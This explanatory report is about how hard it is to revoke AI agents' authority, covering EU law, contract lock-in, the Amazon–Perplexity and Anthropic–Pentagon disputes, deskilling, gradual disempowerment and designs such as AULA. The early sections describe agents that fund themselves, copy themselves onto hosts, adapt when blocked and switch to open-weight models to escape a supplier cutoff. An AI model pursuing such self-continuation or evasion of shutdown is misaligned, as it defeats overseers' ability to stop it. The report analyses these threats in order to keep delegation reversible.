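| 4 | Also change its methods when people block it | No single organisation could |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. If those costs total €45 a day, an agent that earns €60 a day can keep running without a sponsor. If its income fell to €40 a day, savings of €300 would last 60 days, after which it would run out of money even if nobody could switch it off.

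At level 3, stopping an agent depends on whether hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear. With four new copies a week and three removals, the number grows by one a week. With five removals, ten copies would be gone after ten weeks. This calculation assumes that the copies are independent, which they may not be. If all ten use the same model supplier, that supplier can stop them all by closing one account. An agent can avoid this by using models whose weights anyone may download. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* points out that services already sell access to such models for digital currency without requiring an account.

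Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. In June, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* likewise reported that agents could not copy themselves onto outside machines. That may soon change, because Anthropic's Mythos model could, according to the survey, find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

A more recent experiment distinguishes being unchangeable from being unstoppable. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built a tiny neural network of 416 weights whose actions pass through smart contracts on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The weights follow mathematically from the agent's secret key, and the contracts reject any step produced by a different network. On August 2, 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the contracts.

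To keep running, the agent still needs a working blockchain, money in its account, a proof of each step from a computer outside the blockchain, and a signature on each input from a designated key. Suzuki can no longer repair the agent, but controls that computer and key and can therefore halt it by withholding proofs or signatures. Anyone who copied the agent's secret key could also take over the agent, and the contracts provide no way to replace a stolen key.

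The sensible design for the bakery is the reverse of TEE_HEE's, with sealed hardware protecting the owner's money from the agent instead of protecting the agent from her. The hardware keeps the signing key away from the agent, much as the forwarder does with the bank credential. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services of this kind and treats revocation, replacement keys and a kill switch as requirements for them.

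### A European rule that requires a switch

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires some smart contracts to include functions that can stop or interrupt them, particularly to prevent future accidental payments or transfers. This requirement is titled "safe termination and interruption". The article also sets requirements for security, access control, record-keeping, and consistency with the agreement that the contract carries out.

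According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article applies only to smart contracts that carry out a data-sharing agreement, and it covers those who sell applications using such contracts or deploy them for others. It could apply if the bakery's oven sent temperature readings to a repair company through a smart contract, but it would not apply to the contract that pays for flour. The article requires a switch but does not specify who must hold it, so a seller could comply by keeping the only key.

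The European Commission wants to abolish even this. On November 19, 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the requirements would disappear, while *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, from the law firm Kennedys, describes a switch to compliance through harmonised technical standards. The Commission's explanation supports Taylor Wessing's account, because it refers to "the elimination of Article 36".

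The Commission gives two main reasons for deleting the provision. Compliance is expensive because key terms such as "robustness" are unclear and no harmonised standards define them. A stop mechanism is also "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains built on records that nobody can alter. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, also supports deletion and calls the provision impracticable.

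The complaint about unclear terms is fair, but the one about public blockchains is overstated. Builders on Ethereum routinely include pause functions, and a program can refuse future payments even though the record of past ones is permanent. The article is incompatible only with contracts whose makers chose to leave out a way to stop them, which are the contracts it was meant to prevent.

Brando Benifei argues against the deletion in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (June 5, 2026). He accepts that the rules need to be clearer, but wants to keep minimum requirements so that automated data-sharing contracts remain secure and controllable. This is a draft of one committee's advice to the two committees in charge, and Parliament has not adopted it.

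The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the whole package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February, but that date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations because of a split within its largest political group. Final talks between Parliament and the Council cannot begin until Parliament has a position, and Article 36 remains in force in the meantime.

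## Contracts, suppliers and lost skills that make withdrawal too costly

If the bakery's agent pays through ordinary accounts, the owner can stop it the same day. She may still decide not to because she cannot afford the consequences. Lock-in means that a customer is allowed to leave a supplier, but leaving costs too much to be a real choice.

Withdrawing pays only if:

expected loss from keeping the agent > damages + switching cost + cost of doing the work worse in the meantime

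The expected loss is how much more the bakery would spend through the agent, including its fees and the bad flour, than through a competent buyer of its own. The loss need not be the same every month, since a 2.5 percent monthly chance of wasting the whole €20,000 budget also averages €500 a month. The switching cost covers hiring or training a buyer, recovering the records and opening new accounts. The last item covers the higher prices and missed deliveries until the new buyer has learned the job.

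Suppose the expected loss is €500 a month, and the owner looks 22 months ahead.

| | Month 2 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Months left on the contract | 22 | 4 |
| Damages, at €350 a month | €7,700 | €1,400 |
| Switching cost | €400 | €7,500 |
| Cost of buying worse in the meantime | €300 | €4,500 |
| Total cost of leaving | €8,400 | €13,400 |
| Expected loss from staying | €11,000 | €11,000 |
| Does leaving pay? | Yes | No |

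In month 2, the clerk who used to buy the flour still works at the bakery and could start again on Tuesday. By month 20 the clerk has left, and a new buyer would need six months to learn the job, making mistakes that cost €750 a month. The owner has the same legal power to withdraw in both months, and the damages she would owe for doing so have fallen by more than four-fifths, so someone who read only the contract would conclude that withdrawing had become easier.

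The month 20 figures apply only if she would otherwise renew. If she intends to leave when the contract ends, she should leave now, because waiting four months would save €1,400 in damages but cost €2,000 in losses. Leaving was cheapest in month 2, but she had no reason to leave until the bad flour arrived in month 7.

### Terms that raise the price of leaving

A minimum term raises the damages, and automatic renewal can raise them again. If the contract renews for another 24 months unless the owner objects 60 days before it ends, an owner who forgets the date will owe €8,400 instead of nothing.

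An exit fee replaces that calculation with a fixed sum. English courts refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the supplier's legitimate interest, but only when the customer owes it for breaking the contract. The rule usually doesn't apply to a fee for using an exit that the contract offers, so a careful supplier will write the fee that way.

An exclusivity clause may hurt the owner most, even though it costs her nothing on the day she leaves. If every order must go through the agent, she cannot have an employee place every fifth one to stay in practice and in touch with the mill.

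Salesforce, which sells business agents as Agentforce, has long used a standard agreement stating that "payment obligations are non-cancelable and fees paid are non-refundable". Customers also cannot reduce the quantities they bought until the term ends. A customer who leaves has 30 days to ask for its data, after which Salesforce no longer has to keep it. These terms are ordinary for business software and may be adequate for a customer database.

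It fits an agent less well, because the agreement defines customer data as information submitted by or for the customer. That clearly covers the owner's supplier list, but less clearly covers a note the agent made for itself about which haulier will deliver before dawn. A new buyer needs that sort of information.

The provider of a purchasing agent typically holds three kinds of record. The logs contain every order and message. The standing instructions combine the customer's requirements with the provider's own prompts, which the provider will want to keep secret. The agent's accumulated memory may be in a form that only the provider's software can use. Even a complete export may not help the customer much. A file with 400,000 lines of raw logs satisfies most contracts, but two pages of prices, reorder dates and telephone numbers would be more useful to whoever takes over the purchasing.

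### The European right to switch

The EU's Data Act, which also contains the disputed rule on smart contracts, tries to lower some of these costs. Since September 2025 it has given customers of "data processing services", broadly cloud services, a right to move to another supplier or to their own computers:

1. The customer gives notice. The contract cannot require more than two months.
2. The provider has up to 30 days to complete the move and must keep the service running meanwhile. If that is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months but must explain why.
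3. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.
4. Until January 12, 2027, the provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch. From that date it may charge nothing.

The customer can take its inputs, the service's outputs, and related data generated by its use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets. At the bakery, this probably covers the logs and much of the agent's memory, but not the provider's prompts.

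If the owner gave notice on that Monday, she might pay another three months of fees, or €1,500, before the contract ended, though she could still revoke the agent's authority at 10:00. Abolishing switching charges would save her little, because a bakery's purchasing records are small and cheap to move. The Act's definition of those charges also excludes early termination penalties, which would probably cost her more.

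The Act may not cover her agent. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, lawyers dispute what counts as a data processing service, and many software subscriptions may fall outside the definition. The law firm also considers it unsettled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand that the provider transfer the data.

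The Act's wording favours the customer. Contracts must provide that they end once the customer has switched, and must let a customer who does not want a new supplier end the service and have its data erased. The recitals also mention early termination penalties, which suggests that customers can terminate early. The provider's best counterargument is that a right to leave any contract on two months' notice would abolish fixed terms for cloud services, and that legislators would have written this plainly if they had wanted it.

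The Council's version of the Digital Omnibus would settle only part of this. The compromise text, as Greenberg Traurig describes it, would let all providers include "proportionate" early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. A €5,950 penalty for leaving in month 7 would probably count as proportionate, since it matches the provider's lost profit. The full €8,500 in remaining fees would be harder to defend, because the provider would no longer have to pay to serve the bakery.

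The text does not address whether a provider could collect a penalty on top of the fees the customer would otherwise owe. If it could, leaving would cost €14,450, more than staying to the end. A court would presumably call that disproportionate, but an owner with one small contract is unlikely to pay to go to court. The text would also exempt some providers, chiefly smaller ones and those that had heavily adapted a standard service for one customer, from most of the switching rules for contracts signed on or before September 12, 2025.

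### When a shop refuses the agent

The owner or the provider can end the arrangement, and so can the mill, which could block the agent from its portal tomorrow even if both of them wanted it to continue.

Amazon told Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's account, to keep its agents out of Amazon's store. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. On March 9, 2026, a trial judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The appeal court suspended that order while it considered the case.

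On August 4 the court overturned the order. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The anti-hacking statute punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping the assistant get in.

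The reasoning resembles the view that a purchasing agent's orders are the bakery's own orders. That view worked against the owner, who had to pay for them. Here the same idea protects her choice of agent, since a shop that admits her has admitted her tool.

But it protects her only from the hacking laws. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The judges also limited the decision to the evidence before them and left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access. On September 10 the appeals court let its ruling stand, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

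Amazon then relied on its contract with customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent. Users who sent Muse shopping saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

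Contract law puts the user in a worse position than hacking law did. Her agreement with Amazon bars her from letting an agent use her account, even though she has authorised the agent and the account is in good standing. If she sends the agent anyway, she is the one in breach and may lose her account.

Amazon has reasons that go beyond protecting its business. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had already claimed in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also made a commercial objection, that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and it sells AI agents of its own. Perplexity has argued that Amazon wants to suppress a product that undermines its advertising. The appeal judges found that Amazon had only weak evidence of harm to its customers and its security.

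### The case for delegation rights

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that account holders should sometimes be able to use an automated agent even if a platform, such as a shop, objects. The user must be able to revoke the agent's authority, and the agent must act openly as her representative and do only what she could do by hand. The proposed right gives the agent's provider no independent claim to access the platform, and it does not cover bypassing security checks or collecting other people's data.

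Their main argument is that once a user and a provider have spent time and money adapting an agent to one platform, the platform can threaten to shut the agent out unless they hand over some of the benefit. Users and providers who expect this invest less in the first place, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Suppose the bakery, its provider and a platform can together gain €1,200 a year from delegated buying.

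| | Gain if the platform can veto the agent | Gain if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| What bakery and provider can secure without the platform's consent | €0 | €600 |
| Bakery | €400 | €500 |
| Provider | €400 | €500 |
| Platform | €400 | €200 |

If adapting the agent costs the bakery and provider a combined €900 a year, they will do it for €1,000 but not for €800. With the veto, nobody gets the €1,200.

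An unconditional right for users has a drawback, because the provider does not bear all the harm that a careless agent does to the platform or to other customers. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation". A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and revocability, but it could refuse any agent that failed them. Certified delegation performed better in their simulations under the parameter values they chose, but they do not present the simulations as estimates of the Amazon dispute.

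How well certification works would depend largely on who issues the certificates. A platform with a seat on the certifying body could make the tests slow and expensive, and a body funded by providers' fees might pass everyone. Letting third parties refuse an agent can also be useful. If the provider ignored the owner's revocation, the mill could still block the agent without asking anyone. Certified delegation keeps this option because an agent that disregards a revocation fails the standard, whereas a rule requiring platforms to admit every agent would remove it.

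### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, which had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. On February 27 President Trump announced that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and added, "We don't need it" (Nextgov, *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology*, 2026).

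The same announcement allowed six months for withdrawal, but reports differ on which agencies had that long. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop using the technology immediately and that the extra time was for the Pentagon, whose military platforms already had it built in. The government technology publication FedScoop described a six-month deadline for federal agencies generally.

After only a weekend, the State Department, the Treasury and the health department announced on Monday that they had stopped using Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). They could switch to rivals such as OpenAI. It is unclear from their announcements how much work it took to replace the coding assistants and automated workflows that FedScoop found at civilian agencies.

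The Pentagon had a harder time. Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until shortly before the order, according to Fortune (2026), or one of two by Defense One's count. Fortune quotes a Pentagon official who described a "whoa moment" when the leadership realised how far it depended on one supplier "without another alternative". Estimates of how long a replacement would take varied widely:

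| Source | Estimate | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) | Three months or longer | Getting a comparably powerful tool onto classified networks |
| Capacity, citing users inside the department | Up to 18 months | Retraining tools, rebuilding integrations and revalidating systems |

These forecasts date from the first weeks, and some came from people who liked the product and did not want to lose it. The 18-month figure also covers more work, because a new model may be on the network in three months while the systems built around the old one still need another year. But both estimates are much longer than "immediately", and on March 19 Air Force Times (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude. The military had used it in operations during the conflict with Iran.

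The courts then complicated the withdrawal. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). On March 26 a federal judge in California suspended one of the labels. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, but the California judge's block on the wider government ban remained in force, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

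The Pentagon's six-month deadline passed in late August with the lawsuit unresolved. On September 3 the government was still defending the second label, arguing that Anthropic's victory in the other case did not affect it, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Some agencies had left within days, but the wider ban was held up in court within a month, so the withdrawal had no clear end.

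In the decision rule's terms, damages hardly featured in this dispute. The government has more money, lawyers and technical staff than any other customer, and almost all of its difficulty came from switching and from working less well in the meantime. An office that used Claude as a chatbot could open a different one, but staff who had built Claude into other systems had to test and approve each of those systems again. The bakery's agent, with its logins, supplier accounts and sub-agent, is closer to the second case.

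### What people forget when software does the work

The bakery lost a skill the day the clerk left. People who stay can also lose skills gradually, and the best-known evidence of this comes from medicine.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. After its introduction, the appointment date determined whether a patient's examination used the AI, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

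| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, even though the doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without help. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

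That is also a reason for doubt, because the study was observational and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The last row of the table supports this suspicion, since it shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that more easily than lost skill. The study justifies testing for deskilling but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

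Experiments with learners give clearer results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam, when they could not use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish the work significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who only had it write the code.

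These learners failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one, but either problem can hurt a firm that wants its work back. The bakery may have a long-time employee who has forgotten the reorder dates and a new one who never learned them.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) examines a firm that stopped using software which had long handled its fixed-asset accounting. The staff were still responsible for the work, but they discovered how much of it they no longer understood only after the software was gone, and they had to relearn it on the job. A single firm cannot show how common this is, but the case shows why the difficulty of withdrawing is hard to see in advance, since everyone's work looks fine while the software runs.

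### Gradual disempowerment

Could a whole society end up in the bakery's position? Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it could, without any AI system rebelling or any person seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy.
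2. They also do so because they need people. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to keep them reasonably content.
3. AI will be able to replace people in more and more of these roles, and competition will reward the companies and states that let it.
4. As institutions need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases will not fully make up for the difference.
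5. The losses will reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws, for example, and governments that depend on those companies will be slow to resist.
6. People could therefore lose most of their influence over their own future, perhaps permanently.

The second premise has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less answerable to their citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Pensioners are also a problem for the argument. Most no longer work or serve in armies, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in states that still depend on everyone else. That may be true, and no society has yet tested what happens when that dependence ends.

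Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the conclusion on different grounds in a 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong. He doubted this kind of failure was plausible if developers could make each AI system do what its user intended at little extra cost, because people could then ask loyal AI advisers how to keep their influence and act on the advice. He worried more about a small group using AI to seize power, which would call for different precautions.

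His objection is strong where one person's decision is enough, since a loyal adviser could have told the bakery's owner in month 2 to keep the clerk. It is weaker where each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose ten bakeries in a town can each save €200 a month by letting an agent do the buying. Each bakery's loyal adviser recommends the agent, because a bakery that keeps its clerk has to charge more for bread than the other nine. The owners could agree to keep their clerks, but the agreement would collapse if one owner broke it, and competition law might forbid it.

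The owner's switching cost of €7,500 in month 20 was based on her being able to hire an experienced buyer. After all ten bakeries have used agents for a few years, the town may have no experienced buyers left, and training a novice might cost €15,000. Leaving would then cost her €20,900, which would take almost three and a half years to pay off at €500 a month. Her cost of leaving would have risen because the other nine bakeries also used agents, even though her contract and legal power had not changed.

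The claim that firms can lose the skills they need to withdraw from AI agents seems the most secure part of the argument, and it does not depend on predicting extinction or the end of democracy. The larger claim that these losses would spread to states and become permanent rests on historical analogies and a guess about how quickly institutions would react. A town that ran out of flour buyers could train new ones within a year or two, but a country with nobody able to run its tax system or check its benefit decisions would need much longer, and would have to ask the software's supplier to keep everything running in the meantime.

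## Laws and designs proposed to keep delegation reversible

A bakery that wants to take purchasing back from an AI agent can face six obstacles: a contract that penalises leaving, suppliers who have not heard that the agent's authority has ended, permissions that nobody cancelled, actions that can no longer be reversed, code that nobody can stop, and staff who no longer know how to do the purchasing. Legislators, standards bodies, researchers and companies have proposed remedies, but most address only one or two of these obstacles. Most of the rules with legal force were also written for parties other than the bakery.

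### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the plainest legal requirement for an off switch. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people the deploying organisation assigns to oversee a system must be able to decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it through "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

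The last phrase matters more for agents than for most machines. Suppose an agent is replacing the bakery's haulier, and someone stops it after it has cancelled the old booking but before it has made the new one. The bakery now has no lorry. A safe stop would either make the new booking or restore the old one, and somebody has to decide in advance which.

The bakery gets none of this protection because buying flour is not a high-risk use. The Act applies that label only to uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and to AI in regulated products such as machinery. A state agency that lets an AI system decide who qualifies for disability benefits would be covered once the rules take effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules apply from December 2, 2027 for the Annex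 III uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Those dates come from a 2026 regulation that amended the Act. It kept the wording of Article 14 but limited its application in two ways. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well. Also, a system already in use when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An agency that installs its benefits system in November 2027 could run it for almost three years without the required stop function. A private employer that installs hiring software in the same month might never need one, though a supplier that keeps replacing the underlying model will find it hard to argue that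 the design hasn't changed significantly.

Engineers also lack an agreed technical standard for the button. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

Even where it applies, Article 14 covers only the system itself. Pressing the stop button would not cancel the agent's logins elsewhere, notify suppliers that its authority has ended, or empty a payment queue on another company's computer. The article requires that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much, but it does not require the agency to keep anyone who could decide a benefits claim by hand, which would be harder to provide.

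### Withdrawing consent and asking for a human

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has let people withdraw their consent to a company's use of their personal data at any time. Article 7(3) also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The regulation's recitals add that consent is not freely given if a person cannot withdraw it without detriment, which comes closer than most rules to forbidding a penalty for withdrawing.

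Suppose a household lets an agent read its email by pressing one button, and the agent's provider relies on that consent. If the provider then hides the withdrawal option behind four menus, it is probably breaking Article 7(3) of the GDPR, which requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. But providers can often rely on another legal ground, chiefly that they need the data to perform a contract, and then Article 7(3) does not apply. The article also covers personal data rather than authority to spend money, and withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

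Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people generally do not have to accept a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a statute authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Where a statute authorises the decision, as it probably would for disability benefits, the statute must provide the safeguards.

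Courts have had to decide what counts as human intervention. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud, and found that the company's human review had been little more than symbolic. An official who has never decided a benefits claim without the software would struggle to give a more meaningful review, even if she tried sincerely. So Article 22 gives organisations some reason to keep skilled staff, although it doesn't mention skills. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception.

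### Rules that nobody has to follow

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit organisation, has drafted rules closer to the bakery's situation. Its members adopted them on April 15, 2025 to give AI applications that shop for consumers a clear legal framework, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are a non-binding model for legislators, and they were written for consumers, which a bakery buying flour is not.

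A second project could help the bakery more. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes work with the UN's trade law commission, planned to run until November 2026, on model clauses for both businesses and consumers. Two companies could adopt such clauses without waiting for new legislation. The bakery and the mill might agree, for example, that a revocation sent to a named address binds the mill's ordering portal 15 minutes later, so that no court would have to decide how soon the mill should have read it. If the bakery's owner sent a revocation at 10:02, she would pay for an order the agent placed at 10:05, and the mill would bear the loss on one it accepted at 10:20.

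The most detailed practical guidance comes from Singapore, where the Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations that use agents to have procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline, and to consider how reversible an agent's actions are when they assess its risks. For example, an agent that schedules meetings is safer than one that emails outsiders. Under the framework, a person should approve any irreversible action, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment, before the agent takes it. A person should also approve unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

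Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the framework's aim as human oversight that can "effectively override, intercept or review" what agents do. If the bakery's agent had to request approval for each of its 60 monthly payments, the owner would probably stop reading the requests by the third week. IMDA recognises this problem, which it calls alert fatigue, and suggests letting users set their own thresholds. If only four payments a month exceed €2,000, the owner could set the threshold there and read those four requests properly.

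Under the framework, an organisation that buys an agent should also check whether the product lets it keep enough control, and otherwise build its own, choose another or give the agent less to do. Staff should keep their "tradecraft and foundational skills", a point few official texts on AI agents mention. The framework is guidance, so a provider that offers no way to take its agent offline does not break any rule. Still, some organisations have put parts of it into practice. An update on May 20 added case studies on outside suppliers' agents and on people's tendency to over-trust automation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

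In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the American standards agency, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's cryptographic keys, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on somebody's behalf. It proposed to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth, in working systems. That could make it much easier to cancel an agent's permissions, but it would not change the contract or restore lost skills.

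### A registry that would tell everyone

The bakery's agent has dealt with 242 suppliers, and the owner may have to notify all of them. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would let machines do the notifying:

1. The bakery registers its agent. The entry links the agent to the bakery as the legal person responsible for it.
2. The contracts that govern the agent exist in two forms, ordinary wording and a version that software can apply.
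3. Every participating business runs a checkpoint, which tests each of the agent's actions against those contracts before letting it through.
4. When the owner revokes, a central service cancels the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, including the freight sub-agent's.
5. The network carries the cancellation to the other businesses' checkpoints, which refuse the agent from then on. The registry records it afterwards.
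6. The system logs when the authority ended in law and when the agent actually stopped, so that the parties can measure the gap.

None of this needs the agent's cooperation. If the agent had made an unregistered copy of itself at 9:59, the copy would have no valid credential, and the checkpoints would block it. Blycha and colleagues also allow for narrowing the agent's powers instead where a full stop would do too much damage.

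AULA also addresses apparent authority, which can leave the bakery owing money for orders the agent placed after the bakery dismissed it. The bakery and the mill could agree that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the system records it. If their contract required the mill to check the agent's credential, and the mill accepted a bad one, it would struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. If the mill had not received the cancellation, it could still accept orders until the credential expired, and the contract would determine who paid for them.

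An order that the mill accepted at 9:55 stands even if the owner ends the agent's authority at 10:00. This partly answers the objection that easy revocation makes an agent's promises worth less, because suppliers will hesitate to rely on an agent that the owner can dismiss at any moment. AULA might even make those promises worth more, since a checkpoint would confirm at 9:55 that the agent's authority was live, while today the mill has only habit to go on. The objection is stronger for long commitments, such as a promise to buy flour for two years, but the owner can make such a promise herself, in the bakery's name, and it will remain in force after the agent's authority ends.

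Blycha and colleagues would have AULA's software enforce any notice period in the relevant contract before a revocation takes effect. If a contract required 30 days' notice, the checkpoints could go on accepting the agent for 30 days after the owner had withdrawn its authority. At common law, a principal who ignores a notice period ends the authority at once and owes damages. AULA is meant to give the law effect, but it could replace this power to revoke immediately with a right to revoke later, after a delay set by whoever drafts the standard contract. The simplest fix would be a rule suspending the agent during any notice period.

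Businesses outside the system are the larger difficulty. If 60 of the 242 suppliers had joined, the owner would still have to write to the other 182. Whether a registry entry counts as notice to them would depend on legislation that no country has passed. A large customer could push its suppliers to join by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, but a bakery has no such influence over a mill.

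AULA is so far a detailed plan. Blycha and colleagues call its protections design claims and acknowledge that they have yet to provide a formal specification or an account of possible attacks, including those by a dishonest operator of the central service or a checkpoint that forges its own records. Simulations are under way at a supercomputing centre to compare the harm that agents do with and without AULA, but no results have been reported.

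### Authority that shrinks when the evidence does

All of this depends on the owner noticing a problem, and on that Monday she noticed only after two bad deliveries. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that automatically reduces an agent's authority when the reasons for trusting the agent no longer hold.

The principal first sets a ceiling, such as €20,000 a month. Below it, the agent's authority at any moment depends on evidence, such as test results, and a piece of evidence counts only if it passes two tests:

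evidence *e* counts at time *t* if *e* is still valid at *t* and applies to conditions at *t*

To illustrate the second condition, suppose somebody tested the bakery's agent thoroughly when flour cost between €450 and €500 a tonne, and then a bad harvest pushed the price to €700. The test is still genuine and recent, but it is weak evidence of how the agent buys in a shortage. Under the owner's standing policy, the agent's limit might fall to €5,000 a month, with her approval needed for any order above €1,000, even though nobody has changed the agent, its login or the policy. If new tests went well, the limit could rise again, though never above the ceiling.

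Shajari also deals with actions already in a queue. Each time the agent's authority changes, the system raises a version number. In his example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. Before the order goes out, market conditions reduce the agent's limits and the number becomes 42. At the last checkpoint before the market, the system rejects the order because it carries the old number, and the order then needs a fresh approval. This works only if there is a checkpoint where the action takes effect.

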